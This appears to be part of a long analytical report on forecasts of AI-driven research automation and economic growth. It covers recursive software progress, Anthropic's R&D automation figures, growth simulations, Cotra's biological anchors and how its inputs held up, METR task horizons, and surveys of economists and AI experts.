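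That would settle the matter if research effort grew in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. To find out how research effort does respond, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the score. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points must roughly triple research effort, so they put the threshold at 15% more research effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points more than Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. If Claude did not make them any more productive in February 2025, the fourfold increase works out to 9% per point. To reach 15%, Claude would have had to make them nine or ten times as productive.

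The result depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold progress a year, which covers every stage of building a model. With that figure and unchanged research inputs, the ratio rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. They also think the gain per point is rising, which an average over 16 points would hide.

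Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses similar reasoning but considers rapid change more likely. It finds that AI software has improved faster than research effort has grown, so automated research could produce dramatically better systems within months on the same chips. Forethought measures research effort by the number of human researchers, while Cunningham and colleagues also count the chips used for experiments. If those chips produced much of the past progress, crediting all of it to researchers overstates what more researchers could do without more chips. Counting both is the better way to predict progress on a fixed supply of chips, although nobody has good data on how much each contributed.

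### The companies' own figures

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on automated AI research. Its R&D Automation Index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none that Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

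The 26% is the share of work at a certain level of automation, not an increase in the speed of research. Anthropic compiled it from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and nobody outside the company has verified it. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access similar to its employees', which would let them check the figure properly.

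Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that the second figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since longer code is not necessarily better. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* adds that people at the company now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. If writing code takes half of a team's time and only that half becomes eight times faster, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.5/8, or 56%, of the original time, so the team works only 1.8 times as fast.

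This may be why Anthropic's measures of overall speed are so much lower. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company's August risk report describes AI research as significantly faster with AI, but not yet twice as fast. If pace is treated as a measure of research effort, a doubling over the same 16 points would be only about 4% per point, below both the 15% and 7% thresholds. But pace and effort are not quite the same, because doubling the pace takes more than twice the effort when q is below 1.

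The fourfold estimate is weak evidence. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was also about four, but Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed the case about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and did not think the evidence adequately supported its conclusion. It found that the report's staff survey was too small, its questions too coarse and its framing too unreliable to show much about risk. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it, so not all the errors exaggerate AI's contribution.

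Tests with a fixed goal show larger gains. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. In another experiment, AI agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best result the strong model could achieve, while two people closed 23% in about a week. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

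Anthropic also looked at 129 moments in real research sessions when a person had taken a wrong turn. Another Claude model judged that Mythos Preview suggested a better next step in 64% of them. Because Anthropic picked only moments when the person chose badly, the figure doesn't show that Claude's judgement is better than people's overall. The test is more useful for comparing models; the best model of November 2025 scored 51%.

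Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement from OpenAI that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it cannot exceed 100%. The increase shows that OpenAI now uses far more AI coding, but it does not measure how much research that coding produced.

### What full automation of AI research might do

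*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the research equation to several fields in which progress in one speeds up progress in others. Better chips make software research more productive, for example, and a richer economy can pay for more research of every kind. Growth accelerates without limit if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years.

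*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language column on the model in World Commerce Review, puts the requirement even lower, at 13% of tasks if every sector automates the same share. This is partly because diminishing returns have historically been much weaker in computer hardware than in other fields.

These results don't contradict those of Cunningham and colleagues (Basil Halperin worked on both papers). The six-year simulation assumes that companies have already fully automated software research, which even Anthropic's index does not show. The 13% threshold is a condition for growth to keep accelerating, not an estimate of how quickly it would accelerate. In Jones and Tonetti's model, bottleneck tasks make the acceleration very slow. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads fast enough, so the speed of automation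 matters a great deal and has to be estimated from other evidence.

Trammell and Korinek find that automating research might not transform the economy by itself, but would speed up the change that comes once machines can build more machines.

### Two simulations of the whole economy

Epoch AI's GATE model simulates how investment in AI leads to economic growth. Each year, the simulated world divides its output between consumption and investment. Part of the investment pays for AI chips and for research into better chips and algorithms, which increases the effective supply of computing. With more computing, AI can do a larger share of tasks, and companies can run more AI workers on those tasks. The larger combined workforce of people and AI produces more output, some of which is then reinvested.

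GATE counts a task as automated once AI can do it, even if no firm uses AI for it yet. It sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at about 0.6, so shortages of human work hold output back less than in Jones and Tonetti's model, which uses 0.3. Epoch AI tried adding three assumptions that slow growth: AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors are unsure how far automation can go, and displaced workers cannot move to other tasks. With all three, growth still reaches 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and becomes explosive near full automation.

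The weakest part of GATE is investment. The model implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, which is 24% of its output and 50 times the $500 billion commitment to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Adding investor uncertainty and the incomplete rewards for research reduces the share only to about 15%. Its designers, Andrei Potlogea and Anson Ho, suggest that investors may be underestimating AI or may see problems the model omits. They also consider the model's default prediction of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. If real investment is far lower, AI will take over tasks later, and growth at each level of automation will probably be lower too, because companies will have fewer chips to run AI workers on.

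The model also omits robotics for manual work, the gradual spread of technology and the market power of AI companies. Including these would probably lower its growth rates. But it also has no growth in total factor productivity and cannot represent a very fast software feedback loop, and adding these would raise its growth rates. Potlogea and Ho conclude that people should not be highly confident either that explosive growth will happen or that it won't.

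*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the US research institute RAND, compares two imagined economies from 2025 to 2045. In one, AI agents do tasks at least as well as people and can copy themselves. In the other, AI remains a set of specialised tools that make people more productive. Across many runs of a growth model with different assumptions, the agent economy grows faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year and a median of 2.6.

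By 2045, the agent economy is about 3.6 times as large as the tool economy. An extra 3.8 points of growth a year for 20 years would make it only about 2.1 times as large, and an extra 2.6 points about 1.7 times. A few runs in which the agent economy ends up several orders of magnitude larger probably raise the overall figure, so the median is a better guide to an ordinary run. The differences between runs come mostly from how many agents a given amount of computing can support and how much of the economy's investment goes into computing. Sytsma assumes that developers solve the safety problems of autonomous agents and that there are no major transition costs or policy limits. The 3.8 points are the value of having agents under those assumptions, and Sytsma does not present either economy as a prediction.

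### Why firms may be slow

A firm that gives its accountants an AI agent may save some time at once, but larger savings require changes in who approves payments, which records the agent can read and who corrects its mistakes. Such changes take managers' time and often meet resistance from the people whose jobs they affect. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percent a year. Their expectations are relevant because they decide how quickly their firms reorganise, although they may be poor judges of what AI will be able to do.

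Regulation and legal liability can keep people in jobs that AI could do. If an AI system misreads a scan, the patient will want to hold a hospital or doctor responsible. The hospital may have a doctor check every scan, even after AI makes fewer mistakes than doctors. If checking a scan takes a quarter as long as reading it did, each doctor can handle at most four times as many. Insurers and regulators may relax requirements for these checks once they have enough evidence, but it takes a long time to measure how often rare errors happen.

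Physical constraints also slow the change. A company can copy software in seconds, but it needs factories, materials and repair workers to put a robot on each building site. Even AI research faces these constraints, because data centres need land, electricity and the consent of people nearby. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion.

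Reorganisation can make a firm look less productive at first. Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units a year, and the firm assigns 10 of them to redesign its work around AI. Output falls to 90, although the firm still employs 100 people. The redesign is an investment, but the national accounts record little of its value. Once the redesign is finished, the same 100 workers produce 120 units, and measured productivity rises by a third. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve because measured productivity dips and then rises.

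The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss AI after a few years of weak productivity figures, but it cannot hide very fast growth. If firms' unrecorded investment rises from 2% to 3% of output in a year, measured growth is about one percentage point too low. To make 10% growth look like 2%, unrecorded investment would have to rise by about 8% of output that year, and by similar amounts each later year to keep growth looking that low. Anyone who uses the J-curve to explain weak figures should also say when they expect measured productivity to rise, because otherwise no figures could count against the explanation.

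### Electricity, computers and the Census figures

Electricity is the standard example of a slow start. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900 and didn't pass half until around 1920. The economic historian Paul David argued that many factories at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Computers also had a slow start, though a shorter one. IBM launched its personal computer in 1981, and in 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s.

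AI can spread faster than either, since most firms already have computers and an internet connection. The US Census Bureau has surveyed businesses about AI since September 2023, when just under 4% said they had used it in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By autumn 2025 the share was about 10%. The Bureau then changed the question to ask about use in any business function, including marketing and bookkeeping, and the share jumped to nearly a fifth. Much of that jump came from the new wording, so treating the two sets of answers as one trend would greatly exaggerate how fast firms were adopting AI.

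Neither version of the question measures how much a firm uses AI. A company where one employee drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt its operations around agents. The electricity figures measure the share of factory power that came from electric motors, which is closer to measuring how much work the technology did. A comparable figure for AI would be the share of working hours or tasks that firms have handed over to it, which could still be very small when most firms say they use AI.

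## How are dates calculated, and how did the best-known calculation turn out?

Forecasters calculate dates for AI in three main ways. They extrapolate the long-run trend in world output, compare the computing power companies can afford with the amount a powerful AI might need, or extrapolate the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete. The best-known calculation, Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report of 2020, uses the second method. Six years later, researchers can check most of its inputs against real data.

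### Extending the history of world output

The economist Robin Hanson described history as a series of growth modes, each with its own steady rate. His 2000 paper *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* fits a curve in which output doubles every 224,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Each new mode was about 140 to 250 times faster than the one before. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between 9 and 16 days. Each earlier mode had multiplied output a few hundred times before the next began, which Hanson took as a weak sign that a new mode might appear within a century. But he had only two jumps to extrapolate from, and his industrial doubling time is much shorter than the 20 years world output takes to double at its actual growth rate of 3.5% a year.

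David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fits an equation to world output since 10,000 BC, allowing for random shocks. In the equation, growth speeds up continuously as the economy gets larger, so output reaches infinity at a finite date. Roodman's median estimate for that date is 2047. Output can't be infinite, so the equation must stop describing the world before then. World growth has also slowed since the 1960s, although the equation implies it should have sped up.

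Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population in 1960, which reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Annual population growth peaked at about 2% later that decade and has since fallen below 1%, because people chose to have fewer children. The curve had matched centuries of data but failed when the mechanism behind it changed. AI workers could restore a similar mechanism, because an economy could then turn output into more labour. But past output doesn't indicate when such workers will exist.

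### The anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when some project could afford the computing needed to train a transformative AI (TAI) model. A model is transformative if running many copies of it would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra associates this with world economic growth rising from about 3% a year to about 30%, so her date uses the growth-based meaning of AI outweighing people.

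Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Nobody knew how much training compute a transformative model would need, so Cotra derived estimates from the human brain, the one existing example of general intelligence. She called these estimates anchors.

The lifetime anchor is based on the number of operations a brain performs while a person grows up. Cotra put the brain at about 10^15 operations a second, which makes 10^24 over 32 years, or a billion seconds. She raised the figure about a thousandfold, partly because people's designs are usually less efficient than nature's. She also ruled out amounts that companies could already afford. Training AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, had taken about 10^23 operations and cost around $1 million. If that were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built transformative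 AI already. According to Epoch AI's summary of the report, the median for this anchor was about 10^28 operations.

The evolution anchor counts the operations in all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm. She multiplied 10^21 such animals alive at any time by 10^4 operations a second each and by 10^16 seconds, for a total of 10^41 operations, which she considered close to an upper limit. By her estimate, AlphaStar used less computation than all those animals' brains performed in one second, yet it could do far more than the earliest animals with neurons.

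The three neural network anchors carry most of the weight. They use the formula

training compute = F × H × D

F is the number of operations the model performs in a subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much material as a person does in one second. Cotra set F at 10^16, ten times her figure for the brain. H, the effective horizon, is the number of subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. D is the number of episodes of that length the model needs, which rises with its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). If H is 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours, and D is 10^14, the total is 10^16 × 3×10^4 × 10^14 = 3×10^34, which matches the median of her medium-horizon anchor.

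The remaining anchor assumes that the model has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, but learns from very long episodes.

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP, with 2020 algorithms) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon (seconds to minutes) | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon (minutes to days) | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon (weeks to years) | 10^38 | 15% |
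| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these is enough | – | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's judgement. She called the effective horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with her at the foundation Open Philanthropy, reports in *Forecasting transformative AI* that technical reviewers found this part of the analysis the most contentious. He gives the example of writing an essay. A model might need a million attempts at whole essays, or it might only need practice at writing a good next sentence, which takes far less computation.

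### From a requirement to a date

According to Karnofsky, training a brain-sized model on long tasks would have cost about a million trillion dollars in 2021. Cotra assumed that three trends would eventually make such training affordable. The price of computing would halve every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Better algorithms would halve the computing required every two to three years.

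A simplified version of the calculation uses only the medium-horizon anchor. In 2025, $1 billion buys 4×10^26 operations at Cotra's price. Five years of better algorithms have reduced the requirement from 3×10^34 to 8×10^33, which is still 20 million times what $1 billion buys. Each year, cheaper chips shrink this gap by a factor of 1.32, higher spending by 1.41 and better algorithms by 1.30, for a combined factor of 2.43. The gap closes after ln(20 million)/ln(2.43) = 19 years, in 2044. The limit on spending would add about a year.

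This also shows roughly where the median of the full distribution comes from. By the time 3×10^34 is affordable, the three anchors that require less compute are mostly within reach, and they have a combined weight of 35%. About half the range of the medium anchor is also within reach, which adds 15% and brings the total to 50%. The full model, with its limits on prices, spending and algorithms, gives about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalls that her own median in 2020 was about 2050, close to the model's. Reasonable people could get very different results from the same model. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her probabilities for 2036 as 2% with conservative inputs, 18% with her best guesses and 45% with aggressive ones.

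### What happened to the inputs

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from Scott Alexander's newsletter Astral Codex Ten, compared the forecast with events in 2026. It relies on figures that John Crox took from Epoch AI for a report card on a later model by Tom Davidson. Davidson's model added the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

Cotra's forecasts for spending and hardware prices were fairly close. Estimates of the computation used to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in 2025, exceed 10^26 operations, so her forecast of 4×10^26 for that year was about the right size. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares her forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, who took part in a tournament in 2022. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training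 run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but OpenAI's chief executive has said that GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than $100 million to train. Cotra left out the length of training runs, which also grew.

Cotra's biggest error was in estimating how fast algorithms would improve. She expected about 30% a year, and Alexander puts the actual rate at 200%, or a tripling each year. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 program called AlexNet had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She lowered that rate because researchers had worked directly on that benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model. Later research found much faster progress on difficult tasks than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

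Alexander concludes that effective computing grew 10.7-fold a year, because the amount of computing grew 3.6-fold and the efficiency of its use grew threefold. He also gives 3.6 as the total growth that Cotra and Davidson expected. It is unclear where that figure comes from, since Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 multiply to only about 2.4.

### How far one input moves the date

Changing only the rate of algorithmic progress in the simplified calculation, from 2020 onwards, gives these dates:

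| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Source of the rate | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | Cotra's assumption | 2044 |
| 1.7-fold | The AlexNet study, unadjusted | 2039 |
| 3-fold | Alexander's retrospective | 2032 |
| 10-fold | The higher estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list | 2027 |

The date becomes 2030 if the calculation uses the actual growth in physical computing as well as the threefold rate. Crox also got 2030 when he put the Epoch AI figures into Davidson's more detailed model. The bottom row shows that the correct rate is still in dispute and that the choice of rate moves the date by about five years.

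Correcting the rate has little effect on its own, because Cotra also capped how far algorithms could improve. For the medium anchor, she allowed a total gain of about a thousandfold this century. Tripling efficiency every year reaches that cap by 2026, so the date moves only from 2044 to 2043. Nearly all of the shift to 2032 therefore depends on removing the cap. The evidence favours removing it, since six years of tripling already make a 729-fold gain and there is little sign of progress stopping, but nobody can tell from past data where the true limit is.

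The choice of anchor matters more than Alexander suggests when he argues that the differences between horizons hardly matter next to the other inputs. At a growth rate of 2.43-fold a year, each tenfold increase in the requirement delays the date by 2.6 years, so the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors are 18 years apart. At 10.7-fold a year they are only about seven years apart, so an error in the estimated requirement shifts the date less when progress is fast.

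Some critics noticed this weakness early. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that an elaborate model could depend on one or two numbers, and noted that the number for algorithmic progress came from a single study of image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, correctly expected algorithms to improve faster than the model assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for the main trends instead of ranges. A range that included threefold progress would have put much more probability on the 2030s.

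### The requirement is still a guess

The data since 2020 test how quickly computing became cheaper, more plentiful and more efficient, but not how much of it a transformative model needs. The corrected date of 2030 agrees with what many forecasters now expect, but they have seen the same trends, so their agreement is weak confirmation. World economic growth is far below 30% a year, and the 2050 median could prove more accurate than 2030 if a transformative model needs a lot of computing or progress slows.

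Parts of the requirement are becoming testable. If algorithms have improved threefold a year, a 2025 training run of 4×10^26 operations would have required about 10^29 operations with 2020 algorithms. That is ten times the median of the lifetime anchor, and no transformation followed. At the recent pace, the largest runs would pass the short-horizon median of 10^31 by this measure in 2027. If they pass it with no large effect on growth, the anchors that require more computation will look more likely, although the effect might lag behind the training.

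Alexander thinks the short-horizon anchor is already wrong, because AI can now do most tasks that take people seconds and has not become generally intelligent. But Cotra's horizon is the length of experience a model needs to learn from a mistake, which is different from the length of the tasks it can do once trained. Today's language models learn largely by predicting the next word, with further training on longer problems, and they can complete tasks that take people hours. This suggests that models can learn to do long tasks mostly from short training episodes, which is some evidence for the anchors that require less compute.

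### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole method. He argued that the amount of computing needed for human-level AI depends on how a machine uses it, and that nobody knew which method would succeed first. In 1988, Hans Moravec had made a similar calculation based on the brain and predicted human-level AI between 2010 and 2020. Yudkowsky thought Cotra's numbers would be just as irrelevant to the first successful design. He also found it suspicious that her median was 30 years away, because forecasters had for decades predicted strong AI in about 30 years.

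Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the report gives a soft upper bound on the date. If people can afford a crude, expensive route to transformative AI by a certain year, someone will probably have found that route or a cheaper one by then. A new method would bring the date forward. Cotra had already written that, for this reason, her model probably gave too low a probability of transformative AI arriving by dates in the distant future. Karnofsky also thought Moravec's forecast looked impressive for its time, since most people in 1988 would have expected nothing of the kind.

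The reply works for people who expected AI to take centuries, but it doesn't help much with choosing between 2030 and 2050, because an upper bound is compatible with any earlier date. Cotra herself recommended treating the result as a rough central estimate, and on that reading a model that gave a probability of about 8% by 2030 was probably too confident.

Yudkowsky's more specific prediction has held up poorly. He suspected that scaling up the GPT design with the training techniques of the time would produce something like GPT-4 and then stall. Models have improved far beyond GPT-4, but companies also changed how they train them, so his exact claim remains untested. He expected AI well before 2050, either because deep learning would work sooner than Cotra thought or because researchers would find something better. Alexander gives him credit for that reasoning but considers Cotra's framework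 vindicated, because progress has been fairly smooth and has mostly come from more computing power.

Critics of the retrospective answered that this was too generous to the report. Since 2024, AI companies have got much better results by letting models work for longer on each question, an approach known as test-time compute. The original model counts only the computing used in training, so it could not represent this. The critics thought this was the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind. They also rejected the argument that the average of the anchors is sound because the extreme ones cancel out. If a method produces an estimate based on the brains of worms, they argued, its more sensible-looking estimates deserve suspicion too.

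Their second point is stronger. Test-time compute soon becomes expensive, and a one-time gain from it is small compared with the eight orders of magnitude between the largest 2025 run and the medium anchor. But averaging only cancels errors that point in different directions, and Cotra had no evidence that hers did. Nothing measured so far rules out her requirement being wrong by a factor of a million.

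Some of the critics also suspected that if Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep a respectable-looking date. Alexander found this less plausible after looking into it, because the AlexNet study was almost the only usable evidence at the time. In 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, Cotra moved her own median forecast to 2040.

### METR's task horizons

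METR's method measures what AI systems can do, so it doesn't require a guess about how much computing a brain-like machine needs. Skilled people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve showing how an agent's success rate falls as the human time rises, and the agent's task horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the agent itself may finish in minutes.

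In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon's doubling time is about 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. The shorter recent doubling time may reflect a lasting acceleration or a temporary gain from new training methods.

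Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, has a horizon of at least 16 hours. Extending each trend from 16 hours in March 2026, when METR evaluated the model, gives these dates:

| Trend since | Doubling time | One working month (167 hours) | One working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
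| 2019 | 196 days | January 2028 | December 2029 |

In March 2026, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* corrected how METR fitted its curves, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut equals only a third of a doubling, or one to two months of progress. If the horizons of older models stay the same, the doubling time since 2024 also lengthens by about 4%. The choice of starting year matters far more, because it moves the date when horizons reach a working year by two years.

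The current tasks are also too short to measure the best models. METR considers horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable, because few of its tasks take people that long and a handful of results can change the estimate a lot. In June it published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but said they were not robust. METR does not appear to have released a horizon for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 by early October 2026. These tasks cannot show whether the trend has continued, sped up or slowed since the spring.

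Even with a reliable horizon, forecasters can't date another development until they decide how long a horizon it requires. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project guessed AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months to seriously speed up its own development, but he warns that the equivalent figure on METR's chart could be quite different. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, while much paid work involves finding out what a client wants, remembering last year's decisions and persuading colleagues. The time a programmer takes on a well-defined task is a poor guide to how hard an AI would find such work.

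A 50% success rate is also too low for most work that nobody checks. If a project has five steps and an agent has an independent 50% chance of completing each one, it completes the project 3% of the time. At 80% per step it succeeds 33% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 95% of the time. People can check and repair the steps, but then the work still requires human labour.

The horizon also doesn't measure how much of the economy consists of such tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, even infinitely productive software adds only about 2% to US output. A forecaster would also need to know which other jobs the ability carries over to, what the agents cost to run and how quickly firms hand work to them to estimate from a horizon when AI will outweigh human labour.

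## What do economists, AI specialists and forecasters expect now?

Surveys ask people for numerical forecasts based on everything they know, including how they expect firms, workers and governments to respond to AI. Trends in computing and task length don't show those responses. The typical economist expects economic growth in 2050 to be about the same as today, while AI researchers as a group give a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2042. Both forecasts can be right if very capable machines change the economy slowly, as most of the economists seem to believe.

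### Five groups and three scenarios

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. In most results they combine the company staff and policy researchers into one group of 52 AI experts. The survey took eight hours on average, because participants had to explain their forecasts.

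The participants read three scenarios for how AI might develop by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a good assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance software engineer, paralegal and customer service agent, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today, whether or not firms have adopted it.

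On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13% and the public 18%. Participants then forecast the economy in each scenario and made an unconditional forecast, which reflects everything they believe about AI and the rest of the world. The table shows the median answers for 2050. Growth is the yearly average for 2045–2049, and labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

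| Group | Growth, unconditional | Growth, rapid scenario | Participation, unconditional | Participation, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The economists' unconditional forecast for US growth is almost the same as the 2021 to 2025 average of 2.4% a year, but higher than most official and private forecasts, which are around 2% for the rest of this decade. Their forecasts under rapid AI progress would make the economy 25% larger in 2050 than their unconditional forecasts would. They expect labour force participation, which was 62.6% at the start of 2025, to fall to about 59% by 2050 even if AI progress is slow, mainly because the population is ageing. AI therefore accounts for only about four of the roughly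 seven points lost in the rapid scenario, which Karger and colleagues put at roughly 10 million workers.

No group's median forecast is close to 30% growth. The forecasts also fall short of AI outweighing people in income. In the rapid scenario, the economists expect workers to receive 45% of national income in 2050, and the AI experts expect 40%. Even if workers received 40% and taxes took another 10%, the owners of AI would need four-fifths of the remaining income to match what workers earn.

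### Why the economists expect so little

The economists' most common reason was slow and uneven adoption. Karger and colleagues report that the economists often mentioned electrification, cars and personal computers, which all took decades to raise productivity. Others pointed to ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Some doubted that any rich country could sustain double-digit growth, since none has done so before. The economists' forecasts for AI use also show gradual adoption. The median economist expects people to use generative AI in 24% of working hours in 2030 if progress is rapid, and in 62% by 2050.

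Slow adoption explains the 2030 forecasts better than the 2050 ones. Even electric motors took only about twenty years to go from a marginal role in American factories to supplying half the power, and the rapid scenario leaves the same amount of time between its arrival and 2050. An economist who expects only 3.5% growth by then must also believe that something else will hold output back, such as bottleneck tasks or political resistance. The job forecasts suggest bottlenecks. In the rapid scenario, economists expect care and service work to grow from about 46% of the labour force to 57%, while skilled trades and factory work shrink to 8%.

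The low forecasts may also come partly from the survey's design. Participants entered their numbers on a screen that prominently displayed historical data, and Karger and colleagues accept that people may have stayed too close to it. A forecast of 5% looks bold next to a chart on which growth has averaged 2% to 4% for decades. Epoch AI's GATE model, by contrast, produces growth above 20% well before full automation. The economists may have good reasons to reject that result, but we can't tell from the survey how much their forecasts reflect those reasons and how much they reflect the chart.

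### What the experts disagree about

Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) collected published forecasts of AI's effect on growth. He concluded that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve and largely agree about the economics. Karger and colleagues tested this conclusion by splitting the spread of the forecasts into parts.

Each participant gave a low, middle and high estimate of growth, both unconditionally and for the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each set of three numbers. They then used how likely each person thought the rapid scenario was to work out what that person must expect if it did not happen. They dropped answers that could not be reconciled in this way, which made up between 11% and 21% of the economists' answers, depending on the question.

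They then combined the curves. This is equivalent to repeatedly picking a scenario at random according to its probability, then an economist, then a growth rate from that economist's curve. The resulting growth rates vary widely. Statisticians measure this spread by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, which can be split into contributions from each source that add up to the total.

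| Source of the spread among economists | Growth in 2030 | Growth in 2050 | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the economy within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the economy within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

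Most of the spread in economists' forecasts comes from each economist's own stated uncertainty. The rest comes from disagreement between economists, almost all of it about how AI of a given ability would affect the economy.

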